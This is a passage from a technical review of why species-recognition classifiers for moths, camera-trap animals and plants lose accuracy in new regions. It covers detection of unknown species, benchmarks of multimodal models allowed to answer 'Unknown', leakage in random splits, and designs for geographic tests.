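Chen and colleagues built the largest test of this kind for insects, using the AMI collection of moth photographs. They trained separate classifiers for northeastern North America (2,497 species), western Europe (2,603) and Central America (636). The Central American classifier had only 72,188 training images, compared with 870,336 and 1,177,125 for the other two.

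Each classifier then faced pictures from three groups of species it had no label for:

- Local moths are species recorded in or just around the region but missing from the label set. To find them, Chen and colleagues extended each region by 1 degree of latitude and 3 degrees of longitude. This gave 617 species for northeastern North America, 458 for western Europe and 1,724 for Central America, which serve as substitutes for species that nobody has yet documented there.
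- Non-local moths are 4,662 species from Australia, and they simulate introduced species.
- Non-moths are 35,000 pictures of other insects and some arachnids, which also land on moth traps.

They compared 38 detection methods. Some work on the outputs of a finished classifier, others change how it trains, and a third group also train it on auxiliary images, here moths from outside both the label set and the test data. The table gives the AUROC of the maximum softmax probability, followed by the highest AUROC of any method.

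| Region | Local moths | Non-local moths | Non-moths | Accuracy on known species |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northeastern North America | 86.7 / 87.4 | 93.6 / 95.1 | 94.3 / 95.9 | 89.7% |
| Western Europe | 86.0 / 86.0 | 93.2 / 94.8 | 94.5 / 96.5 | 88.4% |
| Central America | 86.7 / 90.0 | 88.0 / 94.0 | 89.0 / 92.5 | 85.4% |

Unknown local moths were the hardest to detect in every region. Chen and colleagues suggest this is because they are more closely related to the known species and so look more like them. In northeastern North America, 75% of the local unknown species share a genus with a known species, compared with 12% of the Australian ones. Relatedness may not be the whole explanation, because in Central America the shares are 45% and 3%, yet the simple softmax method did only 1.3 points better on the Australian moths than on the local ones.

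More elaborate methods that use only the finished classifier gained almost nothing over the maximum softmax probability, and many did much worse. One such method, suggested by the coyote example, uses the highest raw score before softmax. For local moths, it did worse than softmax in northeastern North America (AUROC 73.8) and western Europe (70.7), and matched it in Central America. Some methods also varied widely between training runs. One that measures the distance to the nearest training images scored 39, which is worse than guessing, in one run and about 77 in two others.

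Auxiliary moths helped most in Central America, where training data was scarce. The best method there, Energy, trains the network to give these extra moths low raw scores for every label. It raised the AUROC for local moths by 3.3 points over the best method without extra training. When Chen and colleagues replaced the auxiliary moths with pictures from TinyImageNet, a general collection of web images, the AUROC fell from 90.1 to 85.3. Including more species in the auxiliary set also improved detection of local moths when the total number of images was fixed.

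A detector might react to the background instead of the moth, so Chen and colleagues hid one or the other in 2,292 pictures. The AUROC was 80.0 on the original pictures, 76.0 with the background hidden and 46.6 with the moth hidden, so detection depended on the moth. All the pictures in the main test came from GBIF and were fairly sharp, so performance could be worse on blurry pictures from automatic traps.

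The 197 Panamanian photographs, which Chen and colleagues took on Barro Colorado Island, are a more realistic test. They show 133 species outside the Central American label set, of which 59 are probably undescribed. The DNA of these 59 differs from the closest match in a reference database by more than 1.5%, a common rule of thumb for separating species. Methods that did well on the local moths generally flagged more of the Panamanian ones when the threshold was set to flag under 5% of pictures of known species. This supports using described species as substitutes for undescribed ones.

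Tests on vertebrates are smaller. The paper that introduced COOD (Combined Out-of-Distribution Detection), a method that merges several measures of unfamiliarity, treated Norwegian vertebrates as known and vertebrates from elsewhere as unknown. This setup is closer to Open-Insect's test on Australian moths than to its test on local ones. A good result would be relevant to detecting an escaped exotic animal, but only weak evidence that the method would detect an overlooked species that resembles a Norwegian one.

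### CUBE and boundaries around single species

Most detectors flag images that are unlike all the known species. Tan and colleagues argue that the hardest unknown moths resemble one or two known species very closely, so a detector needs a separate boundary around each known species.

Their method, CUBE, finds the known species that each auxiliary moth most resembles and trains the network to tell them apart. Every known species c has its usual score z_c and a second "exit" score e_c. The probability that a picture resembling species c really shows something else is

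π_c = exp(e_c) / [exp(z_c) + exp(e_c)]

Training pushes π_c towards 0 for real pictures of species c and towards 1 for auxiliary moths that look like it. The program also keeps an average representation of each auxiliary species. If a new picture is closer to one of these averages than to the average of the species it seems to show, that is further evidence of an unknown species. A separate biological model checks whether the proposed name is plausible.

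On Open-Insect's Central American test, CUBE reached an AUROC of 95.8 for local moths, 98.7 for non-local moths and 99.1 for non-moths. Much of the improvement over Chen and colleagues' results comes from a newer network and larger images. With those two changes alone, Tan and colleagues got 92.9 on local moths. A simple use of auxiliary moths raised this to 94.9, and the rest of the method added about one point.

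A variant called CUBE-E, which also uses each photograph's location, reached an AUROC of 99.7 on non-local moths. This result is probably too optimistic, because the non-local pictures come from Australia and their coordinates alone rule out most Central American species. A photograph of a moth that had invaded Panama would have Panamanian coordinates. On the Barro Colorado photographs, adding location lowered the AUROC from 96.1 to 95.7.

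### Multimodal models that can decline to answer

Multimodal models, such as recent versions of GPT and Claude, take a picture and answer in words, so a user can let them answer "Unknown". In *TerraIncognita*, Chiranjeevi, Zaremehrjerdi and colleagues (2025) tested 12 of these models on insects, using 200 pictures of 100 species from iNaturalist and 237 pictures of 100 rare or possibly new species from Central and South America. They call the second group "novel", meaning that the models had probably seen few or no labelled pictures of these species, though the species may well have scientific names. The models had to give the order, family, genus and species, and to answer "Unknown" for any rank they could not identify with confidence.

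The benchmark's "discovery accuracy" measures whether the model gives a species name for known insects and gives none for novel ones. Any species name counts as a success for a known insect, even a wrong one.

| Model | Named a species for known insects | Declined for novel insects |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 61.0% | 55.3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 47.0% | 67.9% |
| o3 | 31.5% | 80.2% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.0% | 87.8% |

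Claude 3 Opus tied for the highest score on novel insects, 87.8%, but it never named a species for the known ones either. Two other models got the same score and named a species for 5% or less of the known insects. A model that always answered "Unknown" would probably also score 87.8%. The average of the two columns is a fairer measure. GPT-4.1 had the highest average, 58%, and flipping a coin would give about 50%. When the models named a species, they were rarely right, since no model's F1 score for known species exceeded 3%.

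These models date from 2024 and 2025, but a test from November 2026 also found low accuracy. Kyoseva describes a study by Gustavo Paez Salamanca, who gave GPT-5.2 10,000 iNaturalist photographs of vertebrates from Colombia, 2,000 for each of five groups. He told the model the country and required it to name a species every time. It identified 9.5% of the photographs correctly, scoring 17% to 19% on mammals and reptiles and under 5% on birds, amphibians and fishes. Accuracy was generally higher for species with more public photographs and lower for recently described ones.

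Paez Salamanca gave the model no option to decline, so the test doesn't measure whether it can detect species it can't identify. The answer also had to match the accepted name exactly, so an outdated name counted as an error. In a separate case, an AI model made a more serious mistake. It was given a camera-trap picture of a small marsupial, *Metachirus myosuros*, and the location, Colombia, but identified the animal as *Bassariscus sumichrasti*, a relative of the raccoon whose known range does not include the country.

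### Answering at genus or family level

When no species is probable enough, a classifier can name a genus instead. It adds up the probabilities of the species in each genus and names the genus if the total is high enough. For example, suppose two moth species in one genus get 0.40 and 0.35, and a species in another genus gets 0.25. With a threshold of 0.7, no species qualifies, but the first genus does, with 0.75. *ProHOC* (Wallin, Kahl and Hammarstrand, 2025) instead trains separate networks for the different levels of a hierarchy and combines their outputs. This method aims to place an unknown species in the correct higher group.

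This can work only if the label set contains a relative. Open-Insect's counts show how often that is the case.

| Region | Local unknowns in a known genus | Local unknowns in a known family | Australian unknowns in a known genus | Australian unknowns in a known family |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northeastern North America | 75% | 99% | 12% | 94% |
| Western Europe | 71% | 99% | 17% | 92% |
| Central America | 45% | 97% | 3% | 73% |

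In Central America, genus labels would leave out over half of the local species the model has no label for, while family labels would cover nearly all of them. These coverage levels are upper limits on the share of species the classifier could place correctly, since it still has to choose the right group.

The multimodal models in TerraIncognita scored far below such limits. The best F1 score for families was 44% on known insects and 17% on novel ones. Even for orders, such as beetles or flies, the best score fell from 100% to 53%. The two sets contain different families, so novelty may not explain the whole drop. A family name is also too vague for many purposes, such as deciding whether a moth is a pest.

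### Enlarging the label set

Adding labels raises coverage c but also gives the classifier more species to confuse. With c = 0.55 and a = 75%, overall accuracy is about 41%. Raising c to 0.80 increases overall accuracy as long as accuracy on covered species stays above about 52%, because 0.80 × 52% is also about 41%.

Magaldi, d'Audiffret and colleagues (2027), in *DeepForestVisionV2*, measured the effect in a camera-trap classifier for African tropical forests. They increased the number of labels from 35 to 64, 61 of them for animals. Some new labels split broad ones such as "monkey" and "bird", and others covered animals that the first version had no label for, including goats, cattle and otters. They tested both versions on videos from Kibale National Park in Uganda.

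| Setting | Videos | Accuracy, 35 labels | Accuracy, 64 labels | Taxa identified, 35 labels | Taxa identified, 64 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forest interior | 17,899 | 89% | 89% | 22 | 29 |
| Riverbanks | 1,016 | 73% | 72% | 4 | 9 |
| Park edge | 146 | 62% | 86% | – | – |

The accuracy figures understate the gain in the first two settings because Magaldi and colleagues scored the old version on its own broad labels. "Monkey" was a correct answer for a red colobus in the old version, while the new version had to name the colobus.

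At the park edge, the old version's accuracy was only 62%, mostly because it had no label for goats. The videos there showed primates in 96 cases and goats in 50, so label coverage c was 96/146, or 0.66, and the old version could not score above 66%. It was right on about 94% of the primate videos.

Rangers could use such a system as an alarm for primates that raid crops. Goats set off 11 false alarms in the old version and none in the new one. The new version missed five primate videos instead of three, which is a small drawback if staff have to respond to every alarm.

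New labels work less well when examples are scarce. For newly named birds on the riverbanks, the average F1 score was 0.53, measured on only 20 videos. All three tests come from a park that also supplied 165,942 of the training videos, so accuracy could be lower in a new region.

For many tropical plants, dried herbarium specimens are the main source of training pictures. PlantCLEF, an annual plant identification competition, tested this approach in 2020 and 2021. Competitors trained mostly on herbarium sheets of about 1,000 species, mainly from the Guiana Shield and the Amazon, then identified plants in field photographs. The organisers scored each photograph as one divided by the rank the model gave the correct species, and averaged the scores. The best competitors scored about 0.18 in both years, equivalent to ranking the correct species fifth or sixth every time. Random rankings would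 score below 0.01, so the models learned something about living plants from dried specimens, but too little to identify them reliably. Both competitions predate today's much larger image models.

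## Why a random held-out split overstates accuracy in use

Most of the high accuracies reported so far come from photographs that developers held out of the same collection they trained on. They usually pick these photographs at random. The argument against expecting the same accuracy in another region has three premises:

1. A random held-out split estimates accuracy on new photographs from the source distribution.
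2. Photographs from the target region follow a different distribution.
3. The model makes more errors on the kinds of photographs that are more common in the target region.

If all three are true, the score is too high for the target region. Without the third, the score might be too high, too low or about right.

### What a random split estimates

The first premise is ordinary sampling theory. If the n test photographs are independent draws from the source distribution, the share that the model labels correctly is an unbiased estimate of source accuracy A, with a standard error of √(A(1 − A)/n). The African savanna classifier scored 84.8% on 85,942 test images, which gives a standard error of 0.12 points. Its accuracy on American photographs was 68.6 points lower. More test images from the source distribution would have reduced the standard error but would not have revealed this loss.

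Whether a change of distribution matters depends on the errors. Let r be 1 for a photograph that the model labels correctly and 0 for any other. Let w = P_T(x,y) / P_S(x,y), which measures how much more common a photograph is in the target region than in the source region. Target accuracy is the average of w × r over the source distribution. Since w itself averages 1,

target accuracy − source accuracy = covariance of w and r

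Suppose a classifier is right on 95% of daytime pictures and 60% of infrared night pictures. If 90% of the source pictures are from daytime, source accuracy is 91.5%. If only half of the target pictures are from daytime, target accuracy is 77.5%. The covariance is −0.14, because the model does worse on night pictures, which are more common in the target region. But if the target region differs only in having more deer that face left, and the model recognises deer equally well from both sides, the covariance is zero and target accuracy equals source accuracy.

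Training tends to make the covariance negative, because the kinds of photographs that are rare in the source distribution are also rare in the training set, and models usually do worse on them. The covariance does not have to be negative. For example, a target region with more daytime pictures than the source would raise accuracy.

The formula covers only photographs that could also occur in the source region. If a species does not live there, P_S is zero and w is undefined, so no reweighting of the source photographs can reproduce the errors on that species. A random split measures none of these errors, because the developer takes the label set from the collection, so every held-out photograph shows a species on the list and label coverage is 100%. In the earlier forest example, missing labels caused most of the geographic gap. *The iWildCam 2019 Challenge Dataset* (2019) introduced the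 first collection designed to test classifiers in a new region with a partly different set of species.

### Leakage between training and test photographs

The first premise can also fail, because wildlife photographs are often not independent. Many camera traps take a burst of pictures each time an animal passes. Suppose a camera takes five frames at one-second intervals, and the developer randomly assigns 90% of all frames to the training set. For any test frame, the chance that none of the other four frames from its burst is in the training set is 0.1⁴, or 1 in 10,000. Almost every test frame therefore has a correctly labeled near copy in the training set, a problem called leakage.

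Leakage raises the score without any change of region. If a share m of the test photographs have near copies in the training set, and the model is right on a share d of these and a share g of the others, then

reported accuracy = m × d + (1 − m) × g

With m = 90%, d = 98% and g = 80%, the reported accuracy is 96%. Photos of animals that later pass the same camera have no near copies in the training set, so the model would classify about 80% of them correctly.

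Volunteers' photographs can leak across a random split in the same way. An iNaturalist observation may include several pictures of one plant, taken within a minute. An observer may also photograph the same garden for years with the same phone, so even pictures from different days share a background and a style.

Photographs from the same camera or site also share a background, but whether this counts as leakage depends on how people will use the classifier. A park that intends to leave its cameras where they are can fairly test the model on new bursts from those cameras, but a park that plans to move them has to hold out whole cameras or sites.

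A random split overstated how accurately a German camera trap's classifier would identify several insect groups in use. In *Insect detect*, Sittinger, Uhler and colleagues (2024) built a trap that films an artificial flower and saves about one picture a second of each insect it tracks. They sorted 21,000 pictures, most of them from six traps in the field, into 27 classes and split them at random. The classifier got 97.2% of the 2,125 test pictures right, including all 52 wasps. They then tested it on 97,671 pictures that five traps took in August and September 2023, none of which were in the training set. Accuracy stayed high for hoverflies but was very low for wasps, beetles, bugs and a mixed class called "other".

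Leakage probably explains part of this drop, since a random split can put pictures of the same insect in both the training and held-out sets, but it is unlikely to explain all of it. Sittinger and colleagues chose the first set of pictures partly for how clearly they showed each class, whereas they kept every picture in the second set. The second set also contains many nearly identical pictures, so a few hard-to-classify insects could lower the score for a whole class.

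### Familiar and unfamiliar camera locations

*Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) tested how much accuracy depends on the background and other conditions at a particular location. Earlier camera-trap studies had not reported accuracy at locations outside the training set. As an illustration, the paper showed that a commercial system recognised a cow in a pasture with 99% confidence, but did not include "cow" among its first five labels for cows on a beach.

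"Recognition in Terra Incognita" uses pictures from 20 camera locations, chosen at random from a larger collection in the American Southwest. Because the locations were all in one region, the animals were much the same at each. The 57,868 pictures covered 15 classes, such as coyote, bobcat and bird. Nine locations were used to test accuracy on unfamiliar cameras, and one more was used for validation. At the other ten, the training pictures came from even days of the month and the test pictures from odd days.

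Splitting by day kept bursts of pictures from being divided between the training and test sets, so accuracy at familiar cameras was less inflated than under a random split. Alternating the days also gave both sets the same mix of seasons. Beery and colleagues had found that splitting at a single date made the test harder because vegetation and animals changed over the year.

The table shows the share of animals that an Inception-v3 network labelled wrongly. The cropped pictures show only the area inside a hand-drawn box around the animal. In the sequence rows, the network's most confident answer across a burst counts as its answer for the whole burst.

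| Pictures | Error at familiar cameras | Error at new cameras | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole pictures | 19.1% | 41.0% | 22.0 points |
| Whole pictures, by sequence | 17.7% | 34.5% | 16.8 points |
| Cropped pictures | 8.1% | 19.6% | 11.4 points |
| Cropped pictures, by sequence | 7.1% | 15.8% | 8.7 points |

The error rate on whole pictures more than doubled at new cameras. Label shift is unlikely to be the main reason, since the mix of species was similar in the two test sets. Including empty pictures as a sixteenth class hardly changed the result (20.8% error at the training cameras and 41.1% at new ones).

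Cropping removes most of the background and halved the loss in percentage points, which suggests that the network had relied on the scenery. But cropping also makes the animal larger and sharper in the network's input, because the network shrinks every picture to 299 by 299 pixels. And the loss did not shrink in relative terms, since errors at new cameras rose by 140% on cropped pictures, compared with 115% on whole ones. Lighting, distance, camera angle and the background left inside the box may account for the remaining loss.

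Beery and colleagues also trained detectors, which draw a box around each animal, and these lost less accuracy at new cameras than the classifiers did. The detectors' mean average precision, which combines how many animals a detector finds with how many of its boxes are right, fell only from about 77% at familiar cameras to 71% at new ones. The drop was less than one point when the detector could use the best frame of each burst.

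Training on four times as many pictures from each location raised accuracy on cropped pictures from new cameras by only about 3 points. Beery and colleagues estimate that a class needs 20 times as many examples, 10,000 instead of 500, for the network to do as well at new cameras as at familiar ones. That estimate is rough, because the lines it is based on fit the data poorly. The whole training set also had only 13,553 pictures, so the 10,000 is probably an extrapolation.

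Schneider, Greenberg and colleagues (2020), in *Three critical factors affecting automated image species recognition performance for camera traps*, found a similar loss in Canada. They used 47,279 pictures from 36 locations in Alberta's parks, in 55 classes that included hikers, vehicles and empty scenes as well as animals. They trained six networks and first tested each on a random tenth of the pictures. For a second test, they divided the locations into five groups, held out one group at a time and averaged the results. The best network scored 95.6% on the random split and 68.7% at new locations, a loss of 27 points. The other five lost between 27 and 29 points.

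Leakage probably explains part of this loss. The cameras took bursts of five frames a second apart, and Schneider and colleagues shuffled individual pictures, so nearly every picture in the random test set would have had a near copy in the training set. Missing species also contributed. Some animals, such as Canada geese, appeared only at certain locations, and when all of those locations were in the held-out group, the network had no training pictures of the species. Averaging over five groups spreads out this effect but does not remove it.

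These experiments measure the effect of moving a camera within one region. Moving it to another region also changes the species it photographs. Beery, Morris and Yang (2019), in *Efficient Pipeline for Camera Trap Image Review*, report that accuracy sometimes falls catastrophically in a new region, and attribute this to both the new backgrounds and the unfamiliar species.

### How often researchers test on new material

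Schneider and colleagues argued that every camera-trap study should report accuracy at new locations, but six years later many still do not. Alsini (2026), in *Eyes in the Wild and Minds in the Loop*, reviewed 201 journal articles published since 2020 that apply AI to camera-trap images, and recorded the most demanding test in each article.

| Most demanding test | Studies | Share |
|---|---|---|
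| New sites | 61 | 30% |
| A different dataset | 39 | 19% |
| A later period | 15 | 7% |
| New cameras within a site | 9 | 4% |
| Random split only | 61 | 30% |
| No quantitative test of generalisation | 16 | 8% |

Of the studies reviewed, 124 (62%) tested a model beyond its training data. The share varied between 51% and 80% from year to year, with no upward trend. With an average of 29 studies a year, chance alone would move the share by about 9 points in a typical year, so a slow improvement could have gone unnoticed. Studies that put a system into the field were no more likely to include such a test, with 42 of 70 (60%) doing so, compared with 69 of the 114 (61%) that used only archived pictures.

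Where researchers did test on new material, Alsini finds losses of six to nearly seventy points across six systems that she considers comparable. Both ends of this range are unusual, so it is a poor guide to the typical loss. The smallest loss, from a macro F1 of 0.96 to 0.91, was for a global classifier that researchers had already retrained on local pictures of 15 Australian species. The largest was for the African savanna classifier on American photographs.

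Alsini attributes much of the loss to fixed backgrounds. In one survey across habitats with different levels of disturbance, a classifier using whole pictures had an F1 score of 0.47 overall, but 0.27 in habitats whose level of disturbance was missing from its training set. With cropped pictures, the scores were 0.77 and 0.73. Cropping therefore removed most of the loss in that survey, a much larger effect than Beery and colleagues found.

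The review's most striking example is an insect detector that scored 96% on paper and 26% in the field. Alsini does not name the study when giving these figures, but it is probably *Prolonged reduction in grassland arthropod activity after mowing revealed by AI camera trap monitoring*, by Künast, Jeschke and colleagues (2026), which is in her reference list. The field test covered 27 grassland plots, and another entry in the review describes 27 solar-powered insect traps in three grassland regions, with data on mowing. Alsini says the detector was trained on a published set of pictures from a do-it-yourself trap, probably the 1,335 pictures that Sittinger and colleagues released for training and testing detectors.

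The 96% and 26% are mean average precision, which here measures how well the detector finds insects, not how accurately it identifies species. In the field test, the detector found 29% of the insects, down from 93%, and 42% of its detections were right, down from 96%. Alsini presents the case in her main text as an example of leaked splits, but her results table lists two further causes. The grassland had a different insect community, and plants grew into the picture. Because all three factors changed together, the 70-point fall doesn't measure leakage alone.

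The review has other limits. One person selected the studies and extracted the data, with AI help in the first screening. She rechecked a tenth of those screening decisions and found no errors, but a second reviewer would have been a stronger safeguard. The search covered only English-language articles in Scopus. The review also excluded conference papers, where much computer-vision research appears, so the 62% may not hold for the whole field.

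The studies also have no common metric, so Alsini did not pool their results. Even within a study, the two figures may measure different things. For a detector tested around Chernobyl, the table lists 81% accuracy per picture and 51% success per event at new cameras. Success required both the right species and the right number of animals, so some of the 30-point difference comes from the stricter standard.

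### Whether only local data can validate a model

O'Shea-Wheller and Murray (2026) argue in *Deep learning in biology faces a transferability crisis* that, for now, the only true evaluation of a model for a particular deployment is a test on data from that deployment. An error rate carries over only if the test pictures vary in the same way as the pictures in use. In the wild, distance, angle, background and the other species present can combine in too many ways for any test set to cover. They conclude that most measures of transferability, and perhaps all, are severely misleading outside tightly controlled settings. One of their examples is MLWIC2, a camera-trap classifier whose accuracy fell from about 97% to as low as 36% on other datasets from the same country.

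This argument is weakest where it infers misleading scores from incomplete coverage. Every test set leaves something out, but by the covariance formula, an omission matters only if it affects the errors. The size of that effect varies a great deal and has to be measured.

Several models trained on pictures from many places have kept most of their accuracy at new sites. Alsini lists a European classifier with 26 classes that scored 97.3% in validation and 93.6% on 213,059 pictures from unseen sites, though it missed a third of the squirrels. MegaDetector, a widely used program that finds animals in camera-trap pictures without naming the species, reached 96% accuracy on animals in three Bavarian regions without local training. At a new site in Australian heathland, it far outperformed a detector trained at a single location, which did no better than chance.

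MegaDetector can also fail badly. In Arctic tundra, it was right on about 95% of pictures triggered by an animal's movement, but on only 56% to 62% of those taken at fixed intervals, where animals can be tiny and far away. In the Everglades, it found snakes in 17% of the pictures that contained them. A system for identifying bats scored 99.3% at the sites it was trained on and 97% to 98% at new sites where the camera's distance and angle matched the training pictures. Where they did not match, accuracy ranged from 18% to 91%.

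The bat results suggest that a test done elsewhere can be informative if users know the conditions it covered. O'Shea-Wheller and Murray's first proposal depends on this. They want researchers to publish their test images and state the conditions under which an accuracy figure should hold, so that users can compare those conditions with their own. They also propose that papers link to online tools where users can try a model on their own labelled pictures.

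Accuracy can vary widely between cameras, so a high average doesn't guarantee high accuracy at a particular one. Jeon, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition*, tested BioCLIP 2 at 546 cameras on several continents without first training it on pictures from any of them. Per-species accuracy exceeded 90% at 161 cameras but was between 50% and 80% at another 162. The model chose only among species known to occur at each camera, which is easier than choosing from a full list. Jeon and colleagues call it an open problem to predict which cameras will have high accuracy.

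Their results support a weaker version of O'Shea-Wheller and Murray's claim. Tests at hundreds of other cameras let a user reasonably estimate how likely the model is to work at a new camera before labelling any pictures from it, provided the new camera resembles the ones tested. To confirm that the model works there, the user has to label some local pictures.

Even local pictures can become outdated as training data. At 20 of the cameras, Jeon and colleagues repeatedly retrained BioCLIP 2 on all the labelled pictures so far and tested it on the next period, usually about a month. Accuracy averaged 53% with standard retraining, compared with 76% for the original model. They attribute the drop to both the small, unbalanced training sets and changes in the animals and background from one period to the next. A random split of a camera's past pictures would have mixed those periods together and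 hidden the changes.

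## How to design a test that measures the gap

An ideal test of the geographic gap would compare two sets of photographs that differ only in region. Real sets also differ in species, number of available training images and label reliability. A tester can't remove all these differences, but a good design separates their effects.

### Defining the target population

Target accuracy is an average over a set of photographs, so the tester must first define that set. For example, "every picture that 60 cameras in a Kenyan conservancy take next year" fixes the place, the equipment, the seasons and the share of empty pictures. "Photographs from Kenya" is too vague because it also covers the different pictures that tourists take of the same animals with a phone app, and the classifier may do better or worse on those.

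The most reliable test set is a random sample from that population, labelled by experts. A tester who samples some habitats more heavily than others has to weight the results by each habitat's share of the pictures. Suppose 80% of a park's pictures come from forest and 20% from riverbanks, and the tester labels 500 of each. If the classifier is right on 85% of the forest pictures and 60% of the riverbank ones, its accuracy for the park is 0.8 × 85% + 0.2 × 60% = 80%. The unweighted average would be 72.5%.

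Leaving out difficult pictures also changes the population that the test represents. A test set from GBIF, for example, omits iNaturalist photographs whose species users could not agree on. These are probably harder to classify than average, so the test overstates accuracy on all the photographs people upload.

### Choosing what to hold out

Developers who don't yet have photographs from the target region must hold out part of their own collection as a substitute. The held-out photographs should be new to the model in the same way that photographs from the target region will be.

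| Planned use | What to hold out | What training and test photographs may still share |
|---|---|---|
| New pictures from the same cameras | Whole days or months | Backgrounds and individual animals |
| New cameras in the same park | Whole cameras | Habitat, species and some individual animals |
| New parks nearby | Whole sites or grid blocks | Climate, most species and some photographers |
| New countries | Whole countries | Habitats that cross the border |
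| New continents | Whole continents | Domestic and introduced species |

A site here is a group of cameras close enough together to photograph the same animals. Volunteers' photographs have coordinates but no camera number, so they can be grouped by grid blocks, which are squares on a map. Keeping all of a volunteer's photographs on one side of the training-test split also helps, because a travelling photographer takes the same phone and habits from block to block.

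Larger geographic units test a bigger shift, but a dataset contains fewer of them. A collection with 500 cameras may cover only a dozen countries and three continents. The accuracy loss measured between two of those continents is a single observation, and it may be a poor estimate of the loss on a third.

The photographs used to choose between versions of a model need the same separation. In its camera-trap benchmark, *WILDS* used one group of unfamiliar cameras for these choices and another for the final test. Choosing with photographs from the training cameras instead lowered the macro F1 at the test cameras only from 31.0 to 29.8, on a scale of 0 to 100. Choosing with the test photographs would be worse, because part of the chosen version's score would be due to luck. Even a properly separated validation set may not identify the best version, because *Improving Baselines in the Wild* found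 only a weak correlation between validation and test scores on this benchmark.

### The dispute over spatial blocks

Ecologists disagree about whether to hold out blocks at all. The dispute began with models that use environmental data to map quantities such as forest biomass. Researchers often test these models by cross-validation, in which they divide the data into several parts, hold out each part in turn and average the results.

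Roberts, Bahn and colleagues (2017), in *Cross-validation strategies for data with temporal, spatial, hierarchical, or phylogenetic structure*, argue for holding out whole blocks of data instead of random points. Nearby places resemble each other, so a random split leaves close neighbours of most test points in the training set, and a model can score well by memorising local conditions. In their simulations and case studies, holding out blocks was almost always the better choice for estimating errors on new data. They also warn that if a block contains all the examples of some habitat, the model has to extrapolate to it, and the test exaggerates the errors for predictions within the sampled area.

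Wadoux, Heuvelink and colleagues (2021) argue the opposite in *Spatial cross-validation is not the right way to evaluate map accuracy*. They define a map's accuracy as an average over all its locations. A random sample of those locations estimates this average without bias, however similar neighbouring locations are. In their experiment with a biomass map, ordinary cross-validation was less biased than the spatial version. When the training data were strongly clustered, both methods were biased, but the spatial version was still more biased.

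Both methods can misestimate a model's accuracy in use. Suppose a model is 90% accurate within 10 km of a training photograph and 70% accurate farther away. If 60% of the photographs it classifies in use come from within 10 km, its overall accuracy is 82%.

| Test | Share of test photographs within 10 km of a training photograph | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Random split of clustered photographs | 98% | 89.6% |
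| Large held-out blocks | 5% | 71% |
| Random sample of the photographs in use | 60% | 82% |

The right test for a classifier depends on where people will use it. If a park uses it in the area that supplied the training images, Wadoux and colleagues' argument for random sampling applies, and the tester should label a random sample of the pictures awaiting classification. If the classifier will be used in a region with no training images, a random split of the source photographs puts the test images too close to the training images. Holding out whole geographic blocks, as Roberts and colleagues recommend, better approximates the distance to the new region.

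Held-out blocks are still only a substitute for photographs from the region where the classifier will be used. A block in Kansas doesn't contain Kenya's mix of species, so a modest random sample of Kenyan photographs measures accuracy in Kenya better than any split of American ones. The analogy with maps is also limited, because a mapmaker can list every location in advance, while a tester can't sample next year's photographs. The tester has to sample this year's and assume that next year's will be similar.

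### Filling a matrix of training and test regions

A tester who has photographs from several regions can train one model per region and test each model on every region. The results form a matrix with a row for each training region and a column for each test region. The diagonal contains the source accuracies, and the other cells contain the target accuracies. Sierra and colleagues' DivShift adds a measure of the distance between the label distributions of the two sets being compared.

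Let A(S,T) be the accuracy of a model trained in region S and tested in region T. The geographic gap compares two cells in the same row, and it has two parts:

A(S,S) − A(S,T) = [A(S,S) − A(T,T)] + [A(T,T) − A(S,T)]

The first bracket compares each model's accuracy in its own training region. The second is the model's shortfall against the target-trained baseline, with both models tested on the same photographs.

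Kalluri and colleagues' results for the United States and Asia show why the geographic gap should be distinguished from the shortfall against a locally trained network. The network trained on American pictures lost about as much accuracy in Asia on objects (19.4 points) as on places (20.1). But its shortfall in Asia against the network trained on Asian pictures was 23.4 points on objects and only 13.3 on places, because the Asian network's home accuracy was 4.0 points higher than the American network's on objects and 6.8 points lower on places.

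That 13.3 is probably too low, because the Asian training pictures of places had less reliable labels, which weakens the baseline. Using all four cells reduces this problem:

home advantage = ½ × [A(S,S) + A(T,T) − A(S,T) − A(T,S)]

If poor training data lowers a model's accuracy by the same number of points in both test regions, the effect cancels out. The effect of a harder test region also cancels out if it lowers both models' accuracy by the same number of points. The home advantage is 19.7 points on objects and 24.4 on places, so by this measure the change of region matters more for places. The formula is less useful when accuracy is near 0 or 100%, because the effects rarely add in this simple way there.

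Every row should use the same network, image size and training procedure. The training sets should also be similar in size, because size alone can produce differences as large as a geographic gap. In *Proposal2Adapter*, Kamakshidasan, Tang and Tasdizen (2026) trained a model on pictures from either 53 or 212 cameras and tested it at new ones. The larger set raised macro F1 by 11.35 points. Some of this gain came from species missing from the smaller set. When the researchers chose cameras that together covered every species, the small sets did better, but adding cameras still raised the score.

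If the source region has 200 cameras and the target region has 50, the target-trained model has less data to learn from, so the source-trained model's shortfall against it looks too small. The tester can randomly reduce the larger training set until the numbers of cameras and images match, and repeat this several times with different draws. The results should also include the target accuracy of the model trained on the full training set, since that is the model users will get.

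### Choosing a baseline

Users can compare the model's accuracy in the target region with source accuracy to see how far it will fall short of the published figure, and with the target-trained baseline to see how much they could gain from local training images.

Comparing source and target accuracy mixes two effects, which *WILDS* illustrates with a program that counts wheat heads in photographs of fields. The program may do worse in a new region because the wheat there looks different. It may also do worse because farmers there sow more densely, which makes the heads harder to separate even for a program trained locally. Measuring the effect of the distribution shift alone requires keeping the test photographs the same while changing the training photographs.

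Machine-learning researchers call a score without distribution shift "in-distribution". *WILDS* describes five ways to get an in-distribution score to compare with the ordinary model's score on the new test set.

| Comparison | Trained on | Tested on | Separates shift from a harder test set? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test-to-test | Target | Target | Yes |
| Mixed-to-test | Source and target | Target | Yes, but may understate the shift |
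| Train-to-train | Source | Source | No |
| Average | All groups | All groups, for comparison with the worst group | No |
| Random split | Source and target, shuffled | Source and target, shuffled | No |

The test-to-test baseline is a model trained on target images. It gives the cleanest comparison, but it needs about as many training images from the target as from the source, and none of the ten datasets in *WILDS* had enough. The mixed-to-test baseline replaces part of the source training set with target images and keeps the total about the same. This model has to fit both distributions, so it may do worse on target images than one trained only on them. On the wheat images, the mixed model scored 63.3% and the model trained only on source images scored 49.6%. Both were tested on the same images, so at least most of the 13.7-point difference must come from the shift.

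#### FMoW

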